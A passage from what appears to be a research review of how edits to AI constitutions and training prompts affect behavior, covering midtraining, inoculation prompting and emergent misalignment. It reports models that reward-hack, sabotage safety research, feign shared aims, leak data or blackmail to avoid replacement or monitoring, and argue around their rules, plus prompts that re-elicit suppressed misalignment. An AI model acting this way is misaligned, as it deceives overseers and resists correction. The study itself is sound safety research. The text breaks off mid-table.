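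A developer can watch for exploitation by having a second, stronger grader score the model throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps and looks for a growing gap between the two graders' scores. A grader that is always slightly too generous adds a constant to its scores, so it can't make the gap grow. But the method fails if the model learns answers that fool both graders. Gupta and Joshi describe a case where this happened after training against graders that reason before scoring, so the developer still needs people to read some of the answers.

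## Retraining on edited constitutions

Gaebler and colleagues could change a few weights at a time because they had first turned Claude's constitution into rubric items. An edit to the constitution's text affects the trained model only through the documents, example answers and verdicts that other models produce from that text. A change in wording can fail to show up in this training data, or it can alter thousands of examples at once.

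Researchers have only recently started to measure which of these happens. Nearly all the edits they have tried are large, such as a new explanation for every rule or a different motivation for the whole document.

### Early comparisons of principles

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced training on written principles in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model criticized and revised its own answers, and a feedback model then compared pairs of answers, each time using one principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Using more principles made the revised answers more varied but didn't improve their harmlessness scores. The researchers tested only the revised answers and didn't retrain a model for each number of principles.

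*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu et al., 2023) tested a much larger edit, replacing the list with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models trained on it became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, so most of the text could be removed without much loss in general behavior. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

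In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) compared principles that describe good behavior with principles that describe bad behavior to avoid. The positive principles matched human preferences better, but after fine-tuning, the models followed the negative principles well and struggled with the positive ones. A developer who chose between two framings by testing them before training could therefore pick the one that the model learns less well.

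### The same cheeses for different reasons

Training examples in which a model prefers cream cheese to Brie don't show whether it favors affordable products, American products or just cream cheese. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this ambiguity in *Model Spec Midtraining* to find out what a specification adds.

Researchers wrote two specifications with the same cheese preferences but different explanations for them. One attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable, accessible things, and the other to a liking for American things. The researchers midtrained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The affordability copy then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, while the pro-America copy took more pro-America positions on economic and cultural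 questions. The effect, tested with four training seeds, was larger with both stages of training than with the documents alone.

This edit replaced the reasons but kept every listed preference. As intended, it changed behavior only on topics other than cheese.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. Li and colleagues had not released all their data and scoring code, so the match was approximate. Baines and colleagues wanted to know whether the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese conversations, or just made it more pro-America in general. To separate the two, they trained each model with and without the documents and with and without the cheese conversations, and calculated

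both − conversations only − documents only + neither

With invented numbers, suppose a model chooses the affordable option 50% of the time with neither, 55% with the conversations, 60% with the documents and 75% with both. The result is 0.75 − 0.55 − 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.10, so the combination adds 10 points beyond the two separate effects. The real results varied a lot:

| Model | Affordability | Pro-America |
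|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 | **+0.16** |
| Gemma | **+0.12** | +0.04 |
| OLMo | −0.01 | **+0.09** |
| Qwen | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Mistral-Nemo | **+0.20** | +0.01 |
| Granite | **+0.08** | **+0.06** |

The six results in bold are clearly above zero, and Gemma's pro-America result is marginal. Only Granite shows a clear effect for both values. Each result comes from a single seed, so some of the differences between models may be random variation.

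Documents about a pro-America specification made several of these models more pro-America without any cheese conversations. Baines and colleagues count this separate effect of the documents as mere spillover, but it matters to a developer who wants to know how sensitive behavior is to the text, because changing the specification changed the behavior.

### Adding reasons or subrules

Li and colleagues also tested their method on a more serious problem. In their evaluation, the model works as a company's email agent and learns from the emails that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The training examples were short conversations that looked nothing like this scenario.

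One specification discussed self-preservation at length, including why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. Midtraining on it and then fine-tuning on examples cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on examples that included reasoning, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%, respectively.

They then compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One only stated the rules. Another added the values and motivations behind each rule, and a third divided each rule into many subrules. The two longer versions were the same length, and all three models got the same amount of training data. The researchers measured how often a model reinterpreted its own rules to justify a harmful action:

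| Specification | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Adding reasons and adding subrules both also reduced harmful actions overall. The two longer versions were equally long, so length can't explain why reasons did better than subrules in Qwen2.5. In Qwen3, the rules alone left so little misuse that the effects of the two additions are hard to tell apart.

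These edits were large, but they left the five core rules in place. Models trained on the version with reasons behaved differently, even though that version arguably required nothing new. This suggests that a reviewer who checks only whether an edit changes what the rules require could miss an important effect on behavior.

### Two percent of the examples

Baines and colleagues built a fictional world to study what happens when documents and examples disagree. The model plays a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages. Under a document called the Charter, the clerk chooses a crew by its qualifications and by how recently and how often it has worked. The Charter never mentions cost, but under the competing motivation, the clerk picks the cheapest crew.

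The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one motivation or the other. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both motivations led to the same choice, and tested it on assignments in which the motivations led to different choices. In a second version, they replaced 164 (2%) of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favored the motivation missing from the documents.

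| Documents | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that fit the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All fit both motivations | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favor profit | 13% |
| Profit | All fit both motivations | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favor the Charter | 46% |

The 164 examples contained at most about 80,000 tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the amount in the documents. The result is less strange than that difference in size suggests, because the 164 were the only fine-tuning examples that favored one motivation over the other. The other 8,028 fit both. Maximizing profit explained all 8,192 examples, while following the Charter explained only 98% of them.

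Adding both examples that favored the Charter and examples that favored profit didn't restore the original behavior. With 10% of examples favoring each and the rest fitting both, each motivation was still weaker than when all the examples fit both. Across three models, varying the mix of examples changed behavior more than even large changes in the number of documents.

The conflicting examples also made the model more sensitive to price. With ambiguous examples, the Charter model kept choosing the Charter's crew even as that crew became more expensive. After the 2% change, it chose that crew much less often as the price difference grew. A test with almost no price difference could have understated the damage.

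In conversation, the two Charter models knew the clauses about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. The chat evaluation therefore missed the 2% edit, which a test of real assignments detected easily.

Baines and colleagues also added opposing examples to Li and colleagues' email-agent setup, where the other examples supported the specification. The effect was smaller but still large. With midtraining, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% with no opposing examples to 31% when 2% of the examples opposed the specification, and to 67% when 20% did. That last rate was the same as before any of this training. Qwen3 was less sensitive and returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the examples opposed the specification.

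With 2% opposing examples, Qwen2.5 still took harmful actions less often with midtraining (31% of cases) than without it (65%). The midtrained model started from a much lower rate, but midtraining gave no visible protection against the effect of the opposing examples, which raised the rate by about 25 points with midtraining and 21 without. However, the rate without midtraining could hardly have risen further, because it was already close to its ceiling of about 67%.

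Li and colleagues had reported that midtrained models were more robust than this. Baines and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the starting point of the original graph. It showed a harmful action rate of about 50% for the midtrained Qwen2.5 with no opposing examples, but the same paper elsewhere reported 5% for that condition, and Baines and colleagues got 3% when they tested the released model. A curve that starts at 50% looks flat because it can't rise much before it reaches the level of an untrained model.

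Developers could easily create this kind of conflict by accident. Suppose a company revises one clause of its constitution and writes new documents about it, but its fine-tuning data still includes a few hundred conversations that follow the old wording. If the rest of the data doesn't touch on the clause, those conversations may determine what the model does. Searching the old data for examples that violate the revised clause is much cheaper than another training run.

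### Rules that nobody demonstrated

A constitution has to cover situations for which nobody has written an example. To test whether one can, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on demonstrations of five of the Charter's seven deciding clauses, so that only the documents covered the other two. The models learned the five demonstrated clauses completely, with or without the documents. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 19% of the time without the documents and 53% with them, while Gemma 3 27B improved only from 26% to 37%.

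Some of that gain came from examples in the documents, such as an incident report that described a clerk applying a clause to a particular voyage. When the researchers replaced the examples with general descriptions of the practice, the gain shrank in both models. Documents written to explain a constitution usually contain many examples, which makes it harder to know what a model learns from the rule itself.

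In another experiment, the researchers invented a programming language, "Python 4", whose rules included ending every line with two semicolons. The documents covered eight main rules, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated four. Before fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air used the other four rules in about 75% of the problems designed for them. After fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, it used them in about 50%. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on fewer documents, the rate fell from 48% to 9%.

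The control models, which were not trained on documents about Python 4, almost never used those four rules, so the documents clearly had an effect. Fine-tuning then weakened that effect, even though none of the examples broke the rules. Training on a thousand programs without a certain feature probably made the model less likely to use it.

A developer who adds a clause without adding examples could run into this problem. The old examples don't contradict the new clause, but if they never show the model following it, they may teach the model to ignore it.

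The method of training on examples also mattered. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, a Gemma 4 model that had read the Charter followed it 34 points more often than a control model. After reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. When the model reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

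### Three motivations for five rules

Khursheed and colleagues wrote their five-rule constitution in three versions. The bare version gave no reasons. In the "assigned" version, the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and the model didn't need to see the point of a rule to follow it. The "value-grounded" version derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. Its reason for honesty, for example, was that Americans who rely on the model can outcompete foreign rivals only if it tells them the truth.

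The bare version is about 420 words long, and the other two are each more than twice as long. The versions also differ in more than motivation, since the assigned version lists what each rule includes, much like the subrules in Li and colleagues' experiment.

The researchers put gpt-oss-20b through the full training process on each version of the constitution. The models learned the motivations in their versions. When asked why they preferred a particular cheese, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, while the value-grounded model talked about benefits to America.

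They then trained the models further, with rewards for breaking either the rule on harm or the rule on gaming evaluations. They left the bare version out of the second experiment. All the models learned to break the rules. Halfway through the training against the harm rule, the models trained on the three constitutions averaged between 55% and 64% harmful answers, compared with 82% for the original gpt-oss-20b after the same training. By the end, this difference had almost disappeared.

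The retrained models still remembered their rules, but they reasoned that the rule didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. The value-grounded model did this about as often as the others, so in this experiment, giving a reason for the rule didn't make a model less likely to argue around it.

The model with assigned rules did better than the other two in only one setting. When the researchers kept rewarding good conduct on ordinary requests during the harmful training, it gave harmful answers in 25% to 31% of cases, compared with 45% to 65% for the others. Each constitution went through the main training process only once, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the text or that particular run caused the difference.

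The three texts prescribe the same behavior on harm, honesty and gaming evaluations. By the standard of the two-by-two table in the first section, a developer should want similar results from an edit that preserves the meaning. The texts differ in other cases. Under the value-grounded version, a disliked foreign cheese should become more appealing if its production moves to Wisconsin, while under the assigned version the preference stays the same whatever happens to the cheese. Questions like this would better test whether the stated reason guides behavior.

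### Deleting the rule on harm

Khursheed and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to deleting one clause. They removed only the section on harm from the bare version of the constitution, removed the matching criteria from the judges, and repeated the whole process.

The model behaved almost as if the section were still there. Before the harmful training, it gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the test requests, about the same as the model with the full bare version. The original gpt-oss-20b did so for 8%. Halfway through the harmful training, the model without the section gave harmful answers to 59% of the requests, in the middle of the range for the three complete constitutions.

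Training on the constitution therefore made the model safer, but the rule about safety was not the reason. The example answers may have taught the model to check its principles before responding, whatever those principles were. Or the training may have strengthened the caution that OpenAI had already trained into gpt-oss-20b. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The deletion was also larger than it sounds, since the section has about 165 words, roughly two fifths of the constitution. Removing a ban is not an instruction to do what the ban covered, especially for a model with earlier safety training. Reversing the rule, or narrowing it to certain harms, would have better tested whether the model learns from this section's text.

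### Documents that lasted and documents that faded

Anthropic and OpenAI have each tested whether the effect of midtraining survives later reinforcement learning, with opposite results. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments at Anthropic, training on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. The researchers also trained several versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness, and the versions previously trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage throughout.

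OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the right action in a dilemma, another on the same number about AIs that chose the wrong one, and the third on neither set. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

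This edit reversed the moral of every story. On multiple-choice questions much like the documents, the three copies of the model ranked in the expected order. On most of the seven chat evaluations, the copy given good examples and the copy given bad ones scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy given neither. On one, the copy given bad examples did better. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

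OpenAI suggested that both sets of documents may have made the model more aware of alignment as a topic, and that this mattered more than what the AI in each story did. The documents were fiction about other AIs and didn't describe a specification for the model itself, so the result is weaker evidence about constitutions than about midtraining in general.

An interpretability team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing a world in which Gemini had certain good traits, and then on conversations that showed those traits. The conversations improved scores on all the alignment evaluations, and the documents improved scores on most of them. But midtraining on the documents took weeks to get working, and early versions of the model could list the traits without reliably acting on them.

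The team also found that training can teach a model to follow a clause but ignore its condition. To teach good judgment about when to act, they generated examples in which the model asked for clarification of a vague request. Each example was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". A model doesn't learn the limits of a rule if every training example shows a case where the rule applies. Changing the condition from "vague requests" to "vague requests with serious consequences" could then have no effect, because the training examples don't show the distinction.

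Kutasov and colleagues, in contrast, found that a short text had a large effect. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 answers to dilemmas similar to those in the test. Every answer avoided the unethical option, but training on them reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with three extra sentences in the instructions, about 75 words on transparency, respect for rules and leaving final decisions to humans, and removed those sentences before training. Training on the new answers reduced misbehavior to about 3%.

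The model did the right thing in both sets of answers. The extra sentences added more discussion of ethics to the answers, and because those 75 words applied to every answer, they changed the whole data set. An edit to a constitution could have an equally large effect if the models that write the training data often consult the edited passage.

### Why the results disagree

The edits differ in size, but size doesn't predict their effects:

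| Experiment | What changed | Later training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, cheeses | The reasons for fixed preferences | The same examples for both versions | Large in Llama, uneven in the six-model repeat |
| Li and colleagues, five rules | Reasons or subrules added | Equal amounts of example data | Less misuse of the rules |
| Baines and colleagues, 2% | 164 examples, with the documents unchanged | None | Very large |
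| Khursheed and colleagues, motivations | The reasons for five fixed rules | Rewards for breaking a rule | Small |
| Khursheed and colleagues, deletion | Two fifths of the text | Rewards for breaking a rule | None visible |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution documents added | Rewards for harmlessness | Lasting improvement |
| OpenAI | The moral of 230,000 stories | Rewards for reasoning and coding | Mostly gone outside similar questions |

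The smallest edit changed 164 examples but had one of the largest effects, whereas reversing hundreds of millions of tokens of stories had very little effect on realistic tests.

The stage of training that the edit reaches explains more. Examples of behavior seem to outweigh documents about behavior when the two conflict. But the stage doesn't explain everything. Khursheed and colleagues did not see strong effects, even though their edits changed the documents, the example answers and the judge. In the cheese experiment, Li and colleagues changed only the documents, and the model's behavior changed substantially.

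A better account is that documents matter most when the rest of training leaves a question open. The cheese conversations didn't settle whether the model should care about price or country, so the documents could determine which it learned. Khursheed and colleagues used examples and a judge that required the same conduct under all three motivations, so the motivation could make little difference. OpenAI's result fits less well, because its later training included no safety examples and the stories should therefore have had plenty of influence. The account can still be right if a model learns less about itself from fiction about other AIs than from documents that name it, but nobody has tested that directly.

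The results also depend on the model. The same documents and conversations had a strong pro-America effect in Llama and none in Qwen, and Baines and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model didn't respond to their documents at any dose. A model with thorough safety training also has less room to improve. This may be part of why giving reasons for the rules reduced their misuse by 18 points in Qwen2.5 and by 6 in Qwen3, and why deleting a safety rule made no difference to gpt-oss-20b.

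Across companies, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning when the rewards favored harmlessness, mostly faded when they were unrelated to it, and was lost when they favored the opposite. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in environments that encourage it. No study has taken one midtrained model through all three kinds of reinforcement learning, so this comparison is between different models, documents and tests.

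It also can't fully explain why Li and colleagues found that reasons helped and Khursheed and colleagues didn't, because Khursheed and colleagues saw little difference between motivations even before the harmful training. On a version of the email-agent test at that point, the value-grounded model took harmful actions about as often as the original gpt-oss-20b, and the other two did so somewhat more often. Li and colleagues' results would predict this direction. But with one run per constitution and an assumed standard deviation of 5 points between runs, two models would have to differ by about 14 points to be significantly different, so an improvement like Qwen3's 6 points would have been too small to detect.

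The two studies also gave different kinds of reasons. Li and colleagues explained the point of each rule. Khursheed and colleagues appealed to national loyalty or the authority of the document, which are motives for obeying the rules that have little to do with their content. Explaining why a rule exists may help a model see what the rule covers, while a motive for obedience doesn't, so both findings could be right. A study could check this by adding each kind of reason to the same rules and training the same model on each version.

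Finally, the choice of measure can hide or exaggerate an effect. Midtraining looks very successful when models are asked about their rules, but Baines and colleagues' models could recite a Charter they no longer followed, and Google DeepMind's could name traits they didn't show. Tests that resemble the training documents also show larger effects than tests of agents carrying out tasks. To find out whether an edited clause changed behavior, a developer has to test the model in situations where following the clause has a downside.

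### Changing a single clause

Very few published experiments retrain a model after changing one clause of its constitution. In the clearest case, Khursheed and colleagues deleted two fifths of a short text. No published experiment seems to have retrained a model after changing a single word, such as "must" to "should". We can't infer the effects of such small edits from experiments on large ones, because the size of an edit has been a poor guide to its effect.

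*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), a study of how language models weigh competing values internally, has a set of edits that would suit such an experiment. It takes constitutions of up to 26 clauses and reverses one clause that ranks two values, such as honesty and helpfulness, while keeping the other clauses fixed. Each ranking has three wordings, and the clauses come in five orders. Reversing the ranking should change behavior, but rewording it or reordering the clauses should not.

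A retraining study could test each of the two rankings in three wordings, for six versions in total. Four training runs per version would make 24 runs, with 12 for each ranking and eight for each wording. Every run would count toward both comparisons, so they wouldn't need separate experiments. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, the formula from the section on retraining comparisons gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 points between the rankings and 7 points between any two wordings.

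For some of the runs on the unedited constitution, the developer needs to regenerate the documents and examples as well as change the training seed. A language model asked twice to write documents about the same constitution will produce two different sets, and the trained models may differ for that reason alone. Without these runs, the study could mistake that variation for an effect of the edit.

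Baines and colleagues reduced this variation by planning the documents for both motivations together. One model planned each document's title, audience and summary using a 52-word description of the fictional world that mentioned neither the Charter nor profit. Another model then wrote each document twice, once for each motivation. For a one-clause edit, the developer could do the same with the original and edited constitutions, so that the two sets of documents share topics and formats and differ mainly where the clause matters.

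## Changing one sentence in the instructions shown during training

Researchers have tested much smaller edits to training prompts than to constitutions, sometimes changing a single sentence or even a single word. These experiments change only the prompt's description of the task and keep the target answers or reward code the same. Such a sentence is in effect part of the specification, because it describes the intended behavior and the model trains on it, though few developers would think of it that way.

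### Insecure code for a security class

The best-known case comes from the 2025 study by Betley and colleagues that discovered emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on coding requests paired with insecure code, where the users hadn't asked for security flaws and the answers didn't mention them. Among other things, the trained models praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

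As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The edit added a short passage to each message, with varied wording. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that, after the edit, the model's answers no longer implied bad intentions.

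Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this control again in *Conditional misalignment*, using questions that resembled the training prompts. They wrapped each question in a note that mentioned preparing materials for a class and specified that the answer would contain no intentional errors. GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom version gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 7.1% of their answers to the wrapped questions were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost none in either case. Both figures are averages over seven seeds. For GPT-4o trained on the classroom version, only 0.3% of answers were misaligned even with the wrapper, so the original result holds up much better for that model.

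### Asking for the unwanted behavior

Inoculation prompting uses this control as a training method. The developer requests or describes the unwanted behavior in a sentence added to the training prompts, then removes that sentence before deploying the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried it on GPT-4.1 with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompts, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They then compared four additions to the insecure-code data:

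| Addition to every training prompt | Did it prevent broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| The assistant is malicious and evil | Yes, almost entirely |
| The assistant's code often has a subtle error | Yes |
| Users often ask the assistant for code | No |
| A meaningless string | No |

The second and third additions were each three sentences long and differed only in the middle sentence. Even a single word could matter, as prompts that mentioned malice prevented nearly all the misalignment, while those that only called the assistant evil were somewhat less effective.

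Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on smaller models in four settings, usually with at least five seeds. In one, they trained Gemma 2B on math conversations in which the user's proposed solution was always correct, which taught the model to agree with users even when they were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this sycophancy. Changing "Behave" to "Respond", an edit most reviewers would readily approve, made the sentence much less effective.

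They also found an easy way to compare wordings before training, which is to measure how strongly each one brings out the unwanted behavior in the starting model. In four cases, this measure correlated with how well the wording worked in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, none of the wordings made the Qwen 2 base model cheat on coding tasks before training, but some still worked well in training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a similar problem with harmful advice, where the prompts often failed to bring out the behavior, possibly because the starting model refused. The paper therefore compared ten rephrasings and kept the best, which asked the model to play a villainous advisor.

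### Permission to hack in reinforcement learning

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to exploit the rewards in real coding environments from the company's own training. These models also became misaligned elsewhere. They sabotaged safety research, for instance, and pretended to share their developers' aims. The researchers then varied one instruction in the system prompt, the text that precedes the conversation, without changing the reward:

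| Instruction, in paraphrase | Reward hacking | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem properly and don't hack | Learned, but later | Higher |
| Please hack | Learned | Much lower |
| The only goal is to pass the tests, and hacking counts as aligned here | Learned | Much lower |

Dubiński and colleagues put the reduction from inoculation at 75% to 90%, and report that Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude. The first row is awkward for developers because most of them would naturally write a prohibition. If training still rewards hacking, the model learns to hack despite the prohibition and also learns to disobey.

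*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the comparison on Llama-3.3-70B, with five training runs per condition. It used 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that only a hack could pass them. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time. These models became more misaligned when the instructions had no permissive sentence, but scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack when the instructions included one. This is good independent support, although the increase in misalignment to be prevented was fairly small. Leaving out one much-criticized test, hacking raised the average misalignment score from 0.265 to 0.298.

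Other replications are less encouraging. Jose and Stastny cite one that found no measurable benefit from inoculation in other open models. That study used one training run of a 7-billion-parameter model for each of six instructions, and the permissive instructions produced the most misalignment on two of its tests. Another group taught Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B to exploit a wide range of coding tasks and saw essentially no broad misalignment, even after adding a prompt that condemned hacking in the strongest terms. A sentence about what hacking means can't make much difference if the model doesn't already connect hacking with bad character.

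The timing of the sentence can also matter. In the successful Anthropic runs, the instructions included the permission both when the model wrote its answers and when it was trained on them. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead added the permission to finished episodes and fine-tuned the model on those, it still became misaligned, especially when acting as an agent. The two experiments used different training methods, so timing may not fully explain the difference.

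Recontextualization, a method by Azarbal and colleagues, also changes the prompt after the model has answered. The model first answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, and the developer then trains it on those answers with a prompt that permits misbehavior. The aim is a model that behaves well even when its instructions allow misbehavior. The discouraging prompt should make the answers better, whereas Anthropic's rewritten episodes still contained the hacks.

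### What the sentence changes

One explanation is that the sentence changes what the behavior implies about the model's character. A malicious assistant would write insecure code for an unsuspecting user, so training on that behavior makes the model more like one, whereas a helpful assistant could write the same code for a teacher. MacDiarmid and colleagues similarly propose that permission to hack breaks a link the model learned in pretraining between hacking and misalignment.

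Alternatively, the model may fully learn the bad behavior but show it only when the instructions include the sentence. It then behaves well in tests because the sentence is missing.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula that is compatible with both. It treats training as a reward for each answer, as in the KL formula from the section on reward edits, and subtracts the part that the sentence already accounts for:

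remaining reward = original reward − β × log(probability with the sentence / probability without it)

Suppose the starting model writes insecure code 1% of the time normally and 50% of the time when a sentence in the prompt asks for it. To make the model always write insecure code, training has to multiply the probability by 100 without the sentence but only by 2 with it. Training with the sentence therefore needs to change the model less, so less can spread to other behavior. If the sentence already produced the target answers every time, the model would learn nothing from the data, including any useful skill.

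Experiments by Tan and colleagues favor the explanation based on character. Their inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the sentence, although they were no longer broadly misaligned. If everything the models learned had depended on the sentence, the insecure code should have disappeared too.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), by contrast, the behavior did depend on the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time when the prompt included the training sentence and almost never when it didn't. That sentence was about passing the test, while Tan and colleagues' sentence described a malicious character, so the two experiments may have inoculated against different things.

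Tan and colleagues also tested whether a sentence has to describe a behavior to limit how much the model learns it. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals when the prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish. Using "You are Bob" as the prompt in this second stage limited the learning of Spanish about as well as a sentence that named the language, so a sentence can have this effect through what the model associates with it. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the learning of capitals, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

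Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, found stronger evidence that learned behavior depends on the sentence shown during training. They trained small Qwen models with irrelevant fixed sentences, such as a claim about the rotation of Venus. In several setups, these sentences partly suppressed what the model learned, including behavior the researchers wanted to keep, which would not be expected if only the meaning mattered. One of the sentences significantly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

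Riché and Warncke also replaced the single inoculation sentence with thousands of paraphrases. This removed all of the benefit for insecure code and most of it for reward hacking. The paraphrases should have implied the same thing about the model's character, so the original benefit seems to have relied partly on the repeated wording. However, some paraphrases may have been weaker than the original, and each condition had only one seed. They still think that, where inoculation works well, most of its effect comes from the sentence's meaning, though they couldn't measure the share.

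They also found that training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another was enough to reduce emergent misalignment substantially. Any sentence that appears only in training creates such a mismatch, so in many of these comparisons, part of the sentence's apparent benefit may come from the mismatch rather than from what it says.

### When a similar sentence appears in use

If bad behavior depends on the training sentence, a user or another developer could bring it back by writing something similar. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every prompt. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant", although the original model did not. Tan and colleagues had already brought misalignment back with a one-sentence prompt about code security. Their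 paper quotes the prompt once with "insecure" and once with "secure".

Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the answer in the same unusual format. Without inoculation, the trained model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions that asked for that format. The researchers then retrained it with the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in the instructions. When the sentence was absent, seven of the ten resulting models never or almost never claimed to be Hitler, but one still made the claim often enough that the researchers counted the inoculation as a failure.

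They tested the nine successful models with other prompts. The training sentence brought the claim back almost 100% of the time. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought it back in up to 90% of answers, depending on the seed, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" had a substantial effect. A different training sentence, about answering as a famous person from the 20th century might, worked much better. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very similar to that sentence brought it back. A developer who tested both models without a system prompt could easily have missed this difference.

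It is hard to guess from a prompt's wording whether it will bring the behavior back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the model's internal state predicted this better. Prompts that put Qwen2.5 models into a state close to the one during training brought back more of the behavior, whether or not their wording resembled the training sentence. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviors.

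The problem may be smaller in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and usually reasons before answering. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, repeating the training sentence produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training data and 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written it. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning.

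Researchers have also tried to make the trigger narrower. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) mixes in other prompts during training, including negations of the sentence. Leaving out the negations increased leakage, which is unwanted behavior under prompts that shouldn't cause it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English description with an invented token that users can't type. Typing the description produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after mixed-prompt training, compared with at most 8% after training with the token. On OLMo, training with the token also removed some of the behavior the model was supposed to keep.

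A model trained with an invented token can also respond to ordinary words with related meanings. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model trained with a token meaning roughly "quarantine" had a misalignment score of 0.21 under the default prompt, 0.43 when the prompt mentioned a simulation and 0.51 when it mentioned quarantine. Negating the training sentence often still brought out misalignment, though the strength varied widely by seed.

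### The same permission in documents

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission before reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in training environments. The model then spoke well of hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own hacks. But when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models not trained on these documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across the five runs without the documents.

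Part of this gap existed before the reinforcement learning, because training on the documents alone raised the model's score on one test, in which it could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being installed. Excluding that test, hacking still raised the average score by 0.134 in the model trained on the documents and by 0.033 in the model that wasn't. One of the permissive sentences also became unreliable on the model trained on the documents, even though the sentence and the documents gave the same message.

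The documents did steer later learning when they introduced a new association. A model trained on documents that described reward hackers as judging actions by their consequences gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association more easily than override one from pretraining. They used one model and one environment, and a larger or better-written set of documents might work. Still, a developer can't assume that a sentence will keep its effect when it is moved from the training prompts into a constitution.

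### Testing the training prompts

A tester should therefore also edit the training prompts, including system prompts, task descriptions, hints about the environment and any warnings against hacking. Different teams often write these prompts, and someone may tidy them up without considering that the model will be trained on the result.

For a sentence that seems important, the tester can train several versions with the same answers or reward:

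| Version of the training prompt | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| The original sentence | The starting point for the comparison |
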